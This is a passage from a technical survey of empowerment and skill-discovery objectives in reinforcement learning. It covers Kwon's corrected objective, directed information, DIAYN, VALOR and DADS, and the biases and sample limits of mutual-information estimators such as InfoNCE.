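The corrected objective has a simpler form. Mutual information can also be written as

I(Ω; sf | s0) = H(sf | s0) − H(sf | Ω, s0)

If the option Ω is the whole trajectory, it includes the final state sf, so knowing Ω leaves no uncertainty about sf. The subtracted term is then zero, and the objective reduces to H(sf | s0), the entropy of the final state given s0. Kwon notes this and counts it as an advantage, since the agent has only one quantity left to learn. But in the definition of empowerment, the subtracted term removes the variety in final states that the agent's actions don't determine. Here it removes none of that variety, because the option already contains the results of every random event.

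The chain rule for mutual information shows how much of the total comes from each source. Kwon doesn't divide the objective this way, but the division follows directly from the formula with the missing terms:

H(sf | s0) = Σ I(a; sf | h) + Σ I(s′; sf | h, a)

Both sums are nonnegative. The first is the average of the action terms when the decoder is exact. It measures how much each action reveals about the final state, given everything that came before, so this information comes from the agent's choices. The second is the average of the transition terms. It measures how much the environment's response reveals about the final state once the action is known, so this information comes from chance.

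Suppose an agent has two actions and one step. Action A flips a fair coin and leads to state s1 or s2 depending on the result. Action B always leads to s3. The final state always reveals which action the agent took, so the information from choice is the entropy of the choice. The coin adds 1 bit whenever the agent picks A.

If the agent picks A half the time, its choice carries 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, and the coin adds 0.5 bits on average, for a total of 1.5. If the agent picks A two-thirds of the time, the three states are equally likely and the total rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, with 0.918 from the choice and 0.667 from the coin. The corrected reward therefore trains the agent to flip the coin more often, even though its choice then carries less information. The original reward is highest at an even split.

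The difference matters more when an agent compares states. Gregor and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its running estimate of empowerment to seek states where it has more control. Suppose one state has four reliable actions with different results, and another has a single action with eight equally likely results. Empowerment is 2 bits in the first state and 0 in the second. With Kwon's reward, the estimates would be 2 and 3 bits, so the agent would head for the second state, where it has no control over the result.

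Ji and colleagues note that papers on empowerment disagree about what counts as the agent's behaviour. It may be the next action, a sequence of actions, or the index of a closed-loop policy. In all three cases, the agent, or whoever samples on its behalf, chooses the behaviour, which does not include its results. A trajectory is different because the environment determines part of it.

### What Kwon's experiments measured

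Kwon compared the original implicit method with both corrected methods on a line, a two-dimensional grid and a tree. In deterministic versions, all three methods quickly reached the maximum because the transition terms are zero there. In random versions, moves could go wrong. On the line, for example, each move went the wrong way 30% of the time. The original method settled below the maximum in these versions, while both corrected methods reached it.

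These comparisons scored agents by the entropy of the final states in their episodes. That is the corrected objective itself, so the results show that the corrections work as optimisation methods, but not that the corrected agents had more control.

In the tree world the two can even conflict. The action "left" moves the agent left with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. The action "right" moves it left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves it in place. If the agent takes exactly one action, the entropy of the result is highest, at 1.37 bits, when it always picks "right". But an agent that always picks the same action conveys no information by its choice. The agent's choice can convey at most about 0.12 bits here, and only if it uses both actions.

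Kwon's largest random test was a 15-by-15 grid containing 35 rooms. The agent had at most 25 actions and could move up, down or right. Each move had a 30% chance of failing, and entering any room ended the run. The original method never learned to reach the distant rooms, while the Gaussian version reached all 35. Kwon attributes the difference to the terms missing from the original reward, which add up over a run. In the corrected reward, a successful move that was essential for reaching the final room is worth up to log₂ (1/0.7), or 0.51 bits.

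This is better evidence for the correction than the tree, because randomness in this grid mostly causes delay and an agent can try again. With unlimited time, it could get to any room it chose. Delays would then carry no information about where it ended up, the transition terms would average zero, and both rewards would have the same maximum, with all rooms equally likely. With only 25 actions, luck affects how far the agent can get, since a journey of 20 moves takes about 29 attempts on average. The original method may have favoured rooms that the agent could choose reliably, or its training may have got stuck. The entropy of the final room doesn't show which of these happened.

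Kwon then added an external reward of 100 for one special room and 1 for any other, minus 0.1 per step. The best strategy is to head for the special room and, if delays make it unreachable, enter the nearest ordinary one. The agent with the Gaussian correction learned this strategy. Agents trained with the original method, or with only the external reward and some encouragement to act randomly, learned to go to the closest room instead. An agent that ends up in many different places is more likely to find a distant reward, whether it got there by choice or by luck. The corrected objective may therefore help exploration even where it overstates control.

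In an appendix, Kwon applied the Gaussian version to a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, with five settings for each motor and episodes of 100 steps. The robot learned forward flips and backflips, including triple backflips, and new behaviours kept appearing throughout training. This shows that the method can handle a more complicated body, but it doesn't test the correction, because the simulation is deterministic.

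### Directed information

The problem of separating an agent's influence from the environment's is older than these algorithms. In communication theory it arises when a sender can see what has come out of a channel and adjust the next signal. In 1990 the information theorist James Massey proposed a measure for this case, directed information. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the definition, which for actions A₁ to Aₙ and the states S₁ to Sₙ that follow them is

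I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next state, beyond what the earlier states already reveal.

Ordinary mutual information between the two sequences also includes influence from states to actions. Suppose a coin flip decides the first state, the agent's next action copies it, and no action affects anything. The actions and states share 1 bit of mutual information, but the directed information from actions to states is zero. Abel and colleagues restate a conservation law that Massey published with Peter Massey in 2005. The mutual information between the sequences equals the directed information from actions to states plus the directed information from states to later actions. In the coin example, the whole bit is directed information from states to actions.

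Capdepuy (2011), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used this measure to extend empowerment to agents that react. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) writes out the formula, and Abel and colleagues give the corresponding maximum over closed-loop agents:

E = max over closed-loop policies of I(A → S)

With a single step this is ordinary channel capacity, so the agent with the coin has an empowerment of 1 bit, not 1.585. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than the open-loop value, because the policies it maximizes over include open-loop plans. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) report that a version of empowerment that takes feedback into account is more robust in noisy environments.

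The original implicit reward of Gregor and colleagues is, on average, a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment as Capdepuy defined it. If the decoder received the full sequence of states instead of only the last one, the action terms would add up to exactly the directed information, because both sums measure the information each action gives about all later states. The last state is only part of that sequence, so the action terms for sf can't exceed the directed information, and an imperfect decoder lowers them further. The entropy that Kwon maximises is not a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment, because it can be positive even when the agent's actions have no effect.

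A theorem by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, places labelled options on the same scale. They consider a person who pursues a hidden goal and prove that

I(goal; trajectory) ≤ I(actions → trajectory) ≤ empowerment

The first inequality requires that the goal affect the states only through the person's actions. An option label also affects the states only through actions, so the result applies to labels too. The first two quantities differ by the influence of any randomness in the actions that the goal doesn't explain. This difference is zero when each goal, or each label, has a deterministic policy.

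None of this work appears to address Kwon's correction directly, but it supports separating choice from chance. Its definitions of closed-loop empowerment count only the information that flows from actions to states, so they exclude random outcomes such as a coin flip.

The original reward is still an imperfect measure of control over the final state. Suppose chance locks one of three rooms, and the agent sees which one before picking one of the other two at random. The decoder also receives this information as part of the history, so the action terms come to 1 bit. Now suppose the agent must choose a plan before it sees which room is locked, such as "the first room, or the second if the first is locked". Its preferred room is open only two times in three, and someone who sees the final room learns at most 0.667 bits about the plan.

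For these three rooms, labelled options give at most 0.667 bits, the original implicit reward gives 1 bit, and Kwon's corrected reward gives 1.585 bits. The 0.667-bit figure measures how well the agent can bring about a result it chose in advance, and the 1-bit figure measures how much it can choose as events unfold. The closed-loop column in the table of noisy grids comes from the implicit reward, so it may somewhat overstate how many places the agent could have reached on purpose.

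## 2018 to 2020: DIAYN and other methods that reward distinguishable skills

The labelled version of variational intrinsic control worked on small grids but was unreliable with neural networks. *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) changed three things about it, and simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward. Two related methods are VALOR (2018), whose decoder reads whole trajectories, and DADS (2019), which learns to predict where each skill leads. All three reward skills that an observer could tell apart, but even a robot that lies still in 20 different poses meets this requirement.

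### The DIAYN objective

At the start of an episode the agent draws a skill z, and it then acts according to π(a | s, z). With Z for the skill, S for a state it visits and A for an action, the objective is

I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

The first term rewards skills that lead to different states, the second rewards varied actions across all the skills together, and the third penalises skills that differ only in their actions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm holding a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an observer can't see how hard the arm grips it, so two skills that differ only in grip shouldn't count as different.

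Writing out both mutual informations gives

(H[Z] − H[Z | S]) + H[A | S] − (H[A | S] − H[A | S, Z])

and H[A | S] cancels, which leaves

H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

H[Z] is constant, because the agent always draws its skill uniformly. H[Z | S] is small when the state reveals the skill. It depends on an unknown posterior, so a decoder q(z | s) takes the posterior's place and gives a lower bound, as in the earlier methods. These two terms become the reward for each step:

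r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

The last term, H[A | S, Z], is the entropy, or randomness, of each skill's actions. Eysenbach and colleagues maximize it with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adds the entropy of the actions to the reward, and they give it a weight of 0.1.

### One round of training

Suppose there are 20 skills. The agent draws one and keeps it for the whole episode, which lasts up to 1,000 steps. At each step, the policy network receives the state and the skill and picks an action. The decoder then receives only the state and assigns a probability to each skill.

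Since log p(z) is −log 20, the reward is log q(z | s) + 3.00 nats. If the decoder gives skill 7 a probability of 0.95, the reward is 2.94 nats. If it gives all 20 skills equal probability, the reward is 0. If it gives skill 7 a probability of 0.001, because the agent has entered states typical of another skill, the reward is −3.9 nats. The reward can't exceed log 20 in any state, which also limits how much information the method can measure.

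Soft actor-critic then adjusts the policy towards actions that led to higher rewards, and supervised learning trains the decoder to predict the skill that the agent drew. Early in training, the skills differ only by chance. The decoder learns to detect these differences and the reward trains the policy to enlarge them, which makes the skills easier for the decoder to tell apart.

The constant log p(z) matters when an episode can end early, even though the policy can't change it. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. Including it makes the reward positive in any state from which the decoder can identify the skill better than chance, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going. In a simulation that stops when the robot falls over, this rewards the agent for keeping the robot upright.

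### Three changes from variational intrinsic control

In the 2016 method, the decoder used only the state where an option ended, so the agent received one reward per option. DIAYN's decoder uses every state, which gives the policy much more feedback. Skills can still share some states. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway, where the skills overlapped and earned little reward, and it learned to move into a large room where the skills could separate.

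The second change is the entropy term. A skill that acts randomly has to stay well away from the others, or its random actions will take it into states where the decoder confuses it with another skill. Eysenbach and colleagues varied the weight of this term for a point moving in a box. With a low weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A higher weight spread them over more of the box, and a very high weight made them hard to tell apart.

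The third change, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider the most important, is that the probabilities of the skills stay fixed. To show why, they added a learned distribution to their own method. The distribution that maximises the objective for the current skills is

p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) = E[log q(z | s)]

Here ℓ(z) is the average log-probability that the decoder gives skill z while the agent is using it. If the decoder typically gives one skill a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3, the agent will draw the first three times as often. The agent then practises the first skill more, and the decoder trains on more examples of it and gives it a higher probability in ambiguous states, so the next update widens the gap. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of recognition to go to scientists who already have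 it.

"Diversity Is All You Need" measured the effective number of skills, exp(H[Z]), which is 50 when the agent draws 50 skills equally often. On the half-cheetah, the simulated running robot that Kwon also used, learning the distribution over skills cut this number about tenfold, so the agent soon practised only a handful of skills. The same happened on two simpler control problems.

With an exact decoder, the formula for p(z) is the Blahut–Arimoto update, which correctly finds the capacity of a fixed channel. The update works poorly here because the skills are still changing, and it drops those that have had little chance to improve. The experiment is evidence about the learned distribution more than about the 2016 algorithm as a whole, since Gregor and colleagues had also suggested a fixed distribution and used it for their grid with 30 labels.

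Changing p(z) during training can also help. In *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, Kim, Lee and Choi (2023) let z be a goal state, so p(z) determines which goals the agent practises. They favour goals that the agent has rarely visited and on which several estimates of its future reward disagree. This directs practice towards goals it has not yet mastered, the opposite of the Matthew effect. On their navigation and robot-arm tasks, their method worked better than the other ways of choosing goals they tried.

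### The optimum on a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for two skills on an N-by-N grid, dividing the cells evenly between the skills maximises the mutual information between skill and state. For example, one skill can take the top half and the other the bottom half. Each skill visits every cell in its half equally often, so any cell identifies the skill. H[Z | S] is then 0, and the mutual information is log 2, the maximum for two skills.

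When action entropy has full weight, the even division of an N-by-N grid scores within (log 4)/(2N) nats of the best possible score, or 0.07 nats when N is 10. The loss comes from cells along the border, where the agent can't choose all four moves equally without crossing into the other half. DIAYN's objective is therefore higher when the border is short, such as one at a doorway between two rooms.

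The paper's proof doesn't establish its claim that this optimum is unique. Two skills that each push against the walls of their own corner are just as easy to identify, so the mutual information between skill and state is also log 2. Only the entropy term favours skills that roam. At the weight of 0.1 that DIAYN uses in practice, roaming over half of a large grid adds only about 0.07 nats per step to the objective compared with staying in a corner.

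### Running, hopping and lying still

On the half-cheetah, DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant, a four-legged robot whose state has 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not in a straight line.

Eysenbach and colleagues also scored the skills with the standard task rewards, which the agent had not received during training. Some hopper skills earned at least 1,000 by hopping or standing for the whole episode, while algorithms trained directly on the hopper reward typically reach 1,000 to 3,000. No ant skill earned more than 1,000, which is about what an ant gets for doing nothing.

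"Diversity Is All You Need" then tested whether the skills help with later tasks. For the half-cheetah, the hopper and the ant, it took the skill with the highest task reward and trained it further on that reward. Averaged over five runs, training from this skill was faster than training from random weights. The comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the skills, on the assumption that only the task reward is hard to obtain.

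A later benchmark, *URLB* (2021), compared DIAYN with other kinds of pretraining on 12 tasks, with ten runs for each. After fine-tuning, DIAYN and the other skill-learning methods did much worse than methods that reward prediction errors or visiting a wide variety of states. The earlier result is consistent with this, because it only compared DIAYN with no pretraining. *URLB* suggests that the cause was the small number of skills, which was only 16 for DIAYN.

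Eysenbach and colleagues also trained a second policy, called a meta-controller, to choose among the learned skills. In one task, the half-cheetah had to clear hurdles 25 centimetres high and 3 metres apart, and the meta-controller chose a skill every 10 steps. In another, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order, at the corners of a square with 4-metre sides. The ant received 1 point for each waypoint and nothing in between, and the meta-controller chose a skill every 100 steps. DIAYN beat two standard algorithms without skills and one that rewards exploration. The ant did even better when the decoder's input was limited to the ant's centre of mass, which builds in the assumption that location matters.

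The decoder can also find a skill that imitates an expert's demonstration. The chosen skill z has the highest product of probabilities q(z | s) over the states the expert visited. With this method, the half-cheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the half-cheetah result. Božić and colleagues used the original settings with 50 skills and reproduced DIAYN's success on the hopper and two simpler problems. On the half-cheetah, however, every skill kept the body in a fixed pose, sometimes on its back. The decoder's error was still low, so training had succeeded by DIAYN's own objective. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) measured how far DIAYN's skills travelled in 1,000 steps. Most half-cheetah skills stayed near the start, though the farthest covered 76.6 units on average.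 No ant skill moved more than about 0.3 units.

Božić and colleagues attribute the difference between robots to how episodes end. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, so skills that make it lie down get no more reward, and they end in similar states that the decoder can't tell apart. The half-cheetah's episode continues whatever happens. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) tested this by running DIAYN on a hopper whose episodes don't end at a fall, and the hopper learned distinct static poses instead of hopping. The hopper's skills therefore depend heavily on the rule that ends the episode at a fall.

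### VALOR: decoding whole trajectories

Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, wanted to encourage skills such as moving in a circle rather than going to a particular place. In their method, VALOR, a decoder predicts the skill once, after seeing the whole trajectory. The reward is the log-probability the decoder assigns to the true skill, plus a small bonus for random actions.

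Achiam and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, in which one network encodes an input and another recovers the input from the code. In VALOR, the agent encodes a skill as a trajectory, and the decoder recovers the skill from that trajectory. The decoder is not given the agent's actions, because the agent could otherwise signal its skill through them alone and ignore the environment.

The decoder is a recurrent network that reads the changes between 11 evenly spaced observations. The wide spacing hides small, fast jitters. A robot gains nothing from holding a particular pose, because every change is then zero.

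VALOR, DIAYN and variational intrinsic control all trained slowly when they had many skills to learn. Achiam and colleagues therefore started with few skills and added more whenever the decoder gave the correct skill a probability of about 0.86, for example from 20 to 31. With this curriculum, an agent controlling a point on a plane learned hundreds of skills that the decoder could tell apart. The researchers caution that the added skills may only divide the same behaviours more finely.

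In the main comparison by Achiam and colleagues, each of the three methods learned 64 skills on a half-cheetah, a swimming robot and an ant. The methods found similar ranges of speed and distance. DIAYN learned faster because it received a reward at every step, but its skills were more prone to move to a fixed state and stay there. Achiam and colleagues used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from Eysenbach and colleagues and found DIAYN's skills less mobile than the original paper had reported.

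VALOR identifies skills from trajectories, but it still learned useless ones. On a simulated toddler whose state has 335 numbers, it learned only 40 skills in 15,000 rounds of training, and none looked like natural crawling or walking. Achiam and colleagues argue that natural movements are a vanishingly small share of all possible ones, and that an objective based only on information doesn't favor them. In a maze, an ant that used VALOR's skills learned no better than one trained from scratch.

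*UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language models, aiming to make different labels produce different responses. It relates the mutual information to the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds.

### DADS: predicting the next state

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, call the two ways of writing mutual information reverse and forward:

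I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) (reverse)

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z) (forward)

DIAYN, VALOR and variational intrinsic control with labels use the reverse form, so they need a network that infers the skill from what happened. The forward form needs a network that uses the skill to predict what will happen, which is harder to train but can be used for planning.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, built DADS on the forward form. They apply it to one transition at a time:

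I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z)

A network q(s′ | s, z) learns to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares this prediction with the average prediction for L skills z₁ to z_L, drawn at random:

r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / ((1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)) ]

Suppose there are 20 skills and the average covers all of them. If only the current skill makes the observed step likely, the ratio is 20 and the reward is log 20, the same maximum as in DIAYN. If every skill makes the step equally likely, the reward is 0.

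The average approximates p(s′ | s), which nobody can compute exactly. Sharma and colleagues point out that an error in this approximation can only raise the estimate, so the objective is not a true lower bound. The average also treats every skill as equally likely in every state, which is reasonable for walking but less so when some skills never reach a given state.

DADS learned forward and backward gaits for the half-cheetah but tended to avoid flips, because the landing is hard to predict. Its ant skills also followed much more consistent paths than DIAYN's. The forward form can't explain this by itself, since the two forms of the mutual information are equal when computed exactly. The use of transitions instead of states probably matters more. A robot can move only a little in one step, so each DADS skill has to keep to a narrow range of movements to remain distinguishable, whereas a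 DIAYN skill can wander anywhere in its own region and stay just as distinguishable.

The main result is that planning with the learned skills, without further training, got the ant closer to new goals than three versions of a method that learns to predict the effect of each action, including one trained on the test goal. The planner simulates sequences of skills with the learned network, runs the first skill of the best sequence for ten steps, and plans again. When the only reward was for arriving, it still worked for goals up to about 20 metres away. As in the waypoint test, the designers had helped by choosing the ant's position as what the network should predict.

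A meta-controller also learned to steer the ant to goals with DADS skills but failed with DIAYN skills. Sharma and colleagues blame the erratic paths of the DIAYN skills. But the failure may partly reflect the set-up, because the meta-controller switched skills every 10 steps, while Eysenbach and colleagues had held each ant skill for 100 steps. A follow-up, *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reused past experience so that DADS needed less data, and tested it on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

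### What the choice of variable rewards

A decoder given only the final state rewards skills for ending in distinct places, whatever the route. A decoder given every state rewards a distinct state distribution, so the agent gains by reaching the skill's own region early and staying there. A decoder given whole trajectories can also reward differences in the order of events, and one given transitions rewards distinct movement at each step, wherever the agent is. The table shows when two skills can be rewarded for differing if the state records only the agent's position.

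| Behaviour of the two skills | Final state | Every state | Changes along a trajectory (VALOR) | Transition (DADS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different routes to the same place | No | Yes | Yes | Where the routes part |
| Full laps of one circle in opposite directions | No | No | Yes | At every step |
| Standing still in different places | Yes | At every step | Only for the trip there | Only for the trip there |

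The state description matters as much as the decoder. If the state included velocity, for instance, a decoder that reads every state could tell the two circles apart.

### Familiar states earn more than new ones

Campos and colleagues showed that both forms give low rewards for new states, the same problem that discouraged exploration in variational intrinsic control. In a familiar state that only one of N skills visits, the reward can reach log N. In a state that no skill has visited, there is no evidence favoring any skill, so an ideal decoder gives each a probability of 1/N and the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets more reward by returning to familiar states than by exploring.

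In a maze with narrow passages, skills trained with either form mostly stayed in the first room. Together they covered about the same area as an untrained policy, with each skill covering part of it. Campos and colleagues left out DIAYN's entropy term in this test, so the result doesn't show how much that term would have helped. But *URLB* and the motionless half-cheetahs suggest that the term is often not enough. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes DIAYN similarly, with unguided exploration producing the variety and mutual information sorting it into skills.

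Campos and colleagues' own method separates these two jobs. It first collects states from across the environment, then learns which states to assign to each skill, and finally trains a policy to reach them. In the maze with narrow passages, their exploration method failed too, but when they supplied the states directly, the resulting skills covered the maze.

Božić and colleagues reply that empowerment implies a preference for familiar states, because an agent has no control over a state it can't yet reach on purpose. They blame the fixed distribution and the use of a single skill throughout each episode. If the agent had to start a new skill after lying down, most of its skills would no longer work, and its reward would fall.

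Better exploration during training would not remove a limit in the objective itself. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, studied DIAYN's exact objective in a five-state world, with no decoder error and no difficulty in training. One of the available first actions reveals an unknown fact about how the world responds to actions, and the others reveal nothing about it. Every optimal set of skills takes the revealing action at most half the time, even though always taking it would reveal more about the world.

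## How far the estimates fall from the true mutual information

An average DIAYN reward of 2.3 nats suggests that an observer can tell about ten skills apart, but the true number may be higher or lower. Most errors in these methods make the estimate too low. The estimate is also the agent's reward, so an underestimate can change what the agent learns.

We can compare an estimate with either the mutual information between the agent's current skills and the states they lead to, or empowerment, which is the most mutual information any set of skills could achieve. Even an accurate estimate for the current skills can fall far below empowerment.

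### Which way each error pushes

An imperfect decoder lowers the average estimate by the divergence that the 2015 bound leaves out. The decoder also lags behind the policy during training. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) points out that training fits the decoder to stored data from earlier policies, whose posterior only approximates the current one. Suppose each of two skills used to reach its own room nine times in ten and now always does. The true information has risen to 1 bit, but a decoder that still gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 yields an estimate of 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.85 bits.

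If the estimate is also an average over the stored data, it describes a mixture of old policies, which may carry more or less information about the skill than the current policy. If skill 1 went left in the first half of training and right in the second, and skill 2 did the reverse, the stored data as a whole contain no information about the skill, although the direction identifies it within each half.

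The number of skills, N, caps the mutual information at log N. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) convert the average reward in bits into an effective number of skills by raising 2 to the power of that average in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*. An agent with 16 skills can score at most 4 bits, even in a grid where it could reach 103 cells and its empowerment would be 6.69 bits. Training may also stop well below the cap if reinforcement learning never finds a policy that separates the skills.

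Testing a decoder on its own training data can make the estimate too high. Suppose 20 skills behave identically in a world with continuous states, so that no recorded state occurs twice. A large enough network could memorise which skill produced each state. The estimate on those data would then be log 20, or 3.00 nats, although the true mutual information is zero. The lower bound holds for a decoder fixed before the test data are collected, so a reliable estimate needs new episodes.

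Small changes to the reward can have the same effect. Strouse and colleagues found it helpful to replace negative rewards with zero. In an early version of their paper they justified this as a tighter lower bound, but they later withdrew the argument. Replacing a negative average with zero would be valid, because mutual information can't be negative, but they replaced each negative reward separately. If two skills are indistinguishable and the decoder is 90% sure of one or the other at random, the rewards average −0.74 bits. With the negative rewards set to zero, the average rises to 0.42 bits, even though the true mutual information is zero.

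| Source of error | Compared with the current skills' information | Compared with empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect or outdated decoder | Too low | Too low |
| Averaging over old policies' data | Either way | Too low |
| Only N skills | No error | Too low if empowerment exceeds log N |
| Policy search that stops early | No error | Too low |
| Testing on the decoder's training data | Pushes up | Pushes up |
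| Setting each negative reward to zero | Pushes up | Pushes up |

### The log K ceiling

Some methods estimate mutual information by a matching test instead of a decoder with normalised probabilities. The most common version is InfoNCE. It takes one x, the y that occurred with it, and K − 1 other values of y drawn at random. A network f, called the critic, scores how well each y fits x, and the estimate is

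I_NCE = E[ log ( exp f(x, y₁) / ((1/K) Σ exp f(x, yₖ)) ) ]

where y₁ is the true partner. The sum in the denominator includes y₁, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log K. A perfect score on a multiple-choice question with 128 options is worth at most ln 128, or 4.85 nats, however much x reveals about y. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that when the true information is larger than log K, a powerful network can be expected to reach about log K after a few rounds of training and stay there.

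The log K ceiling rises with K, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) describes the estimate as exact in the limit of infinitely many samples. Researchers accept the ceiling because the estimate varies much less from batch to batch than other estimates do. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), Poole, Ozair and colleagues found that the existing lower bounds have either a large systematic error or a large variance when the true information is large, and they built a family of bounds that trades one for the other. For large K, the estimator in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) behaves like a family that runs between two older bounds, NWJ and the tighter Donsker–Varadhan, neither of which has a log K ceiling.

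McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, compared several estimators on correlated Gaussian variables whose true mutual information is known. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on 128 samples per step. The table gives the results in nats.

| True value | InfoNCE | NWJ | Donsker–Varadhan | Difference of entropies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
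| 4.13 | 2.73 | 1.99 | 2.72 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.25 | 10.27 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 50.46 | 61.96 | 104.18 |

The last column shows their own method, which estimates H(X) and H(X | Y) separately and subtracts the second from the first. The result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. The method did about as well when they fitted distributions of the wrong shape, but they chose the settings of every estimator by comparing its final result with the true value, which is unknown in a real problem.

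InfoNCE can also overestimate mutual information when samples are not independent, because the proof that it is a lower bound assumes independence. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) gave all pairs in a batch a shared random component, and the estimates exceeded the true value. In reinforcement learning, states from the same episode are also dependent, so estimates from a batch of them may be too high.

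### What a finite sample can certify

The log K ceiling belongs to one estimator. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit for all of them. Suppose a method takes n samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. For n of at least 50, that number will, with probability at least 96%, be no more than

2 ln n + 5 nats

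A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take roughly 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The reason is a version of the birthday problem. If a source has many more than n² equally likely outcomes, n draws will probably all be different, as they would be if it had infinitely many. The samples look the same, so a reliable lower bound on the entropy can't be much above ln n², or 2 ln n. The same limit applies to mutual information between discrete variables, since it can't exceed the entropy of either one. McAllester and Stratos extend the result to continuous variables.

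McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit of ln n for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates as a need for exponentially many samples. An earlier paper on MINE, a popular neural estimator, had claimed that far fewer samples were enough. They traced that claim to an error in the paper's proof.

The theorem hardly restricts skill discovery with a modest number of skills. Fifty skills carry at most 3.9 nats, well below the theorem's limit of 12.8 nats for even 50 samples. More importantly, the theorem covers methods that assume nothing about the distribution, but in skill discovery the designer chooses the distribution of skills, so H(Z) is known exactly. Only H(Z | S) has to be estimated from data, and the decoder's average error is an upper bound on it.

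McAllester and Stratos show that such an average is easy to measure. If the decoder never gives any skill a probability below 0.001, then 10,000 new episodes, with one state taken from each, are enough to estimate its average error to within about 0.11 nats at 99% confidence. Subtracting the error and this margin from H(Z) gives a certified lower bound on the mutual information, even when H(Z) is large. The limit applies fully when the entropy of the states must be estimated, as in Kwon's corrected objective.

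These theorems don't rule out learning a policy from the estimate. Reinforcement learning depends on which behaviours score higher, and an uncertified estimate can still rank them correctly. A ceiling on the estimate affects training only when the estimate gets close to it. Once a decoder can identify every skill with certainty, the reward is log N in every state the agent visits, and moving the skills further apart doesn't increase it.

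### Why unfamiliar states earn too little

Decoder error affects training long before that point. Campos and colleagues showed that a state no skill has visited earns a reward of about 0. Yet if only one skill goes through a new door, being in the room beyond identifies that skill with certainty, so the reward there should be the maximum, log N. The decoder can't make that identification until it has been trained on states from the room. Meanwhile, the policy learns to stay out, so the decoder never gets the examples that would correct it.

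Strouse and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a decoder to be unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when different skills visit the same states, and only a change in the policy can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and visiting the same states again reduces it. The standard reward penalises both equally, which Strouse and colleagues call pessimistic exploration. It should penalise only aleatoric uncertainty, since epistemic uncertainty means the decoder still has something to learn.

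*Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes a related "dead loop" in which the decoder can't tell the skills apart, so the reward is uninformative and doesn't push the policy to make them differ. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) makes the same point about the start of training, when all the skills end near the starting state. Nearly equal rewards barely change the policy, so the decoder has nothing new to learn from.

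### A bonus for disagreement

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Strouse and colleagues train several decoders from different random starting weights. In familiar states the decoders have learned from the same evidence and should agree, even if they agree that the skill is uncertain. In new states their guesses depend on their starting weights and may differ. The method, DISDAIN, adds a bonus to the usual reward:

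r = H[average of the decoders' predictions] − average of H[each decoder's prediction]

Suppose there are two skills and two decoders. If one decoder assigns 90% probability to skill 1 and the other assigns 90% to skill 2, their average is 50:50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the bonus is the difference, 0.53 bits. The bonus is zero if the decoders agree, whether they both predict 50:50 because both skills often visit the state or both assign 90% to the same skill. It measures how much the agent would learn about which decoder is correct by seeing which skill led to this state, and it shrinks as the decoders converge. But it would also be zero in a new state if all the untrained decoders happened to make the same prediction.

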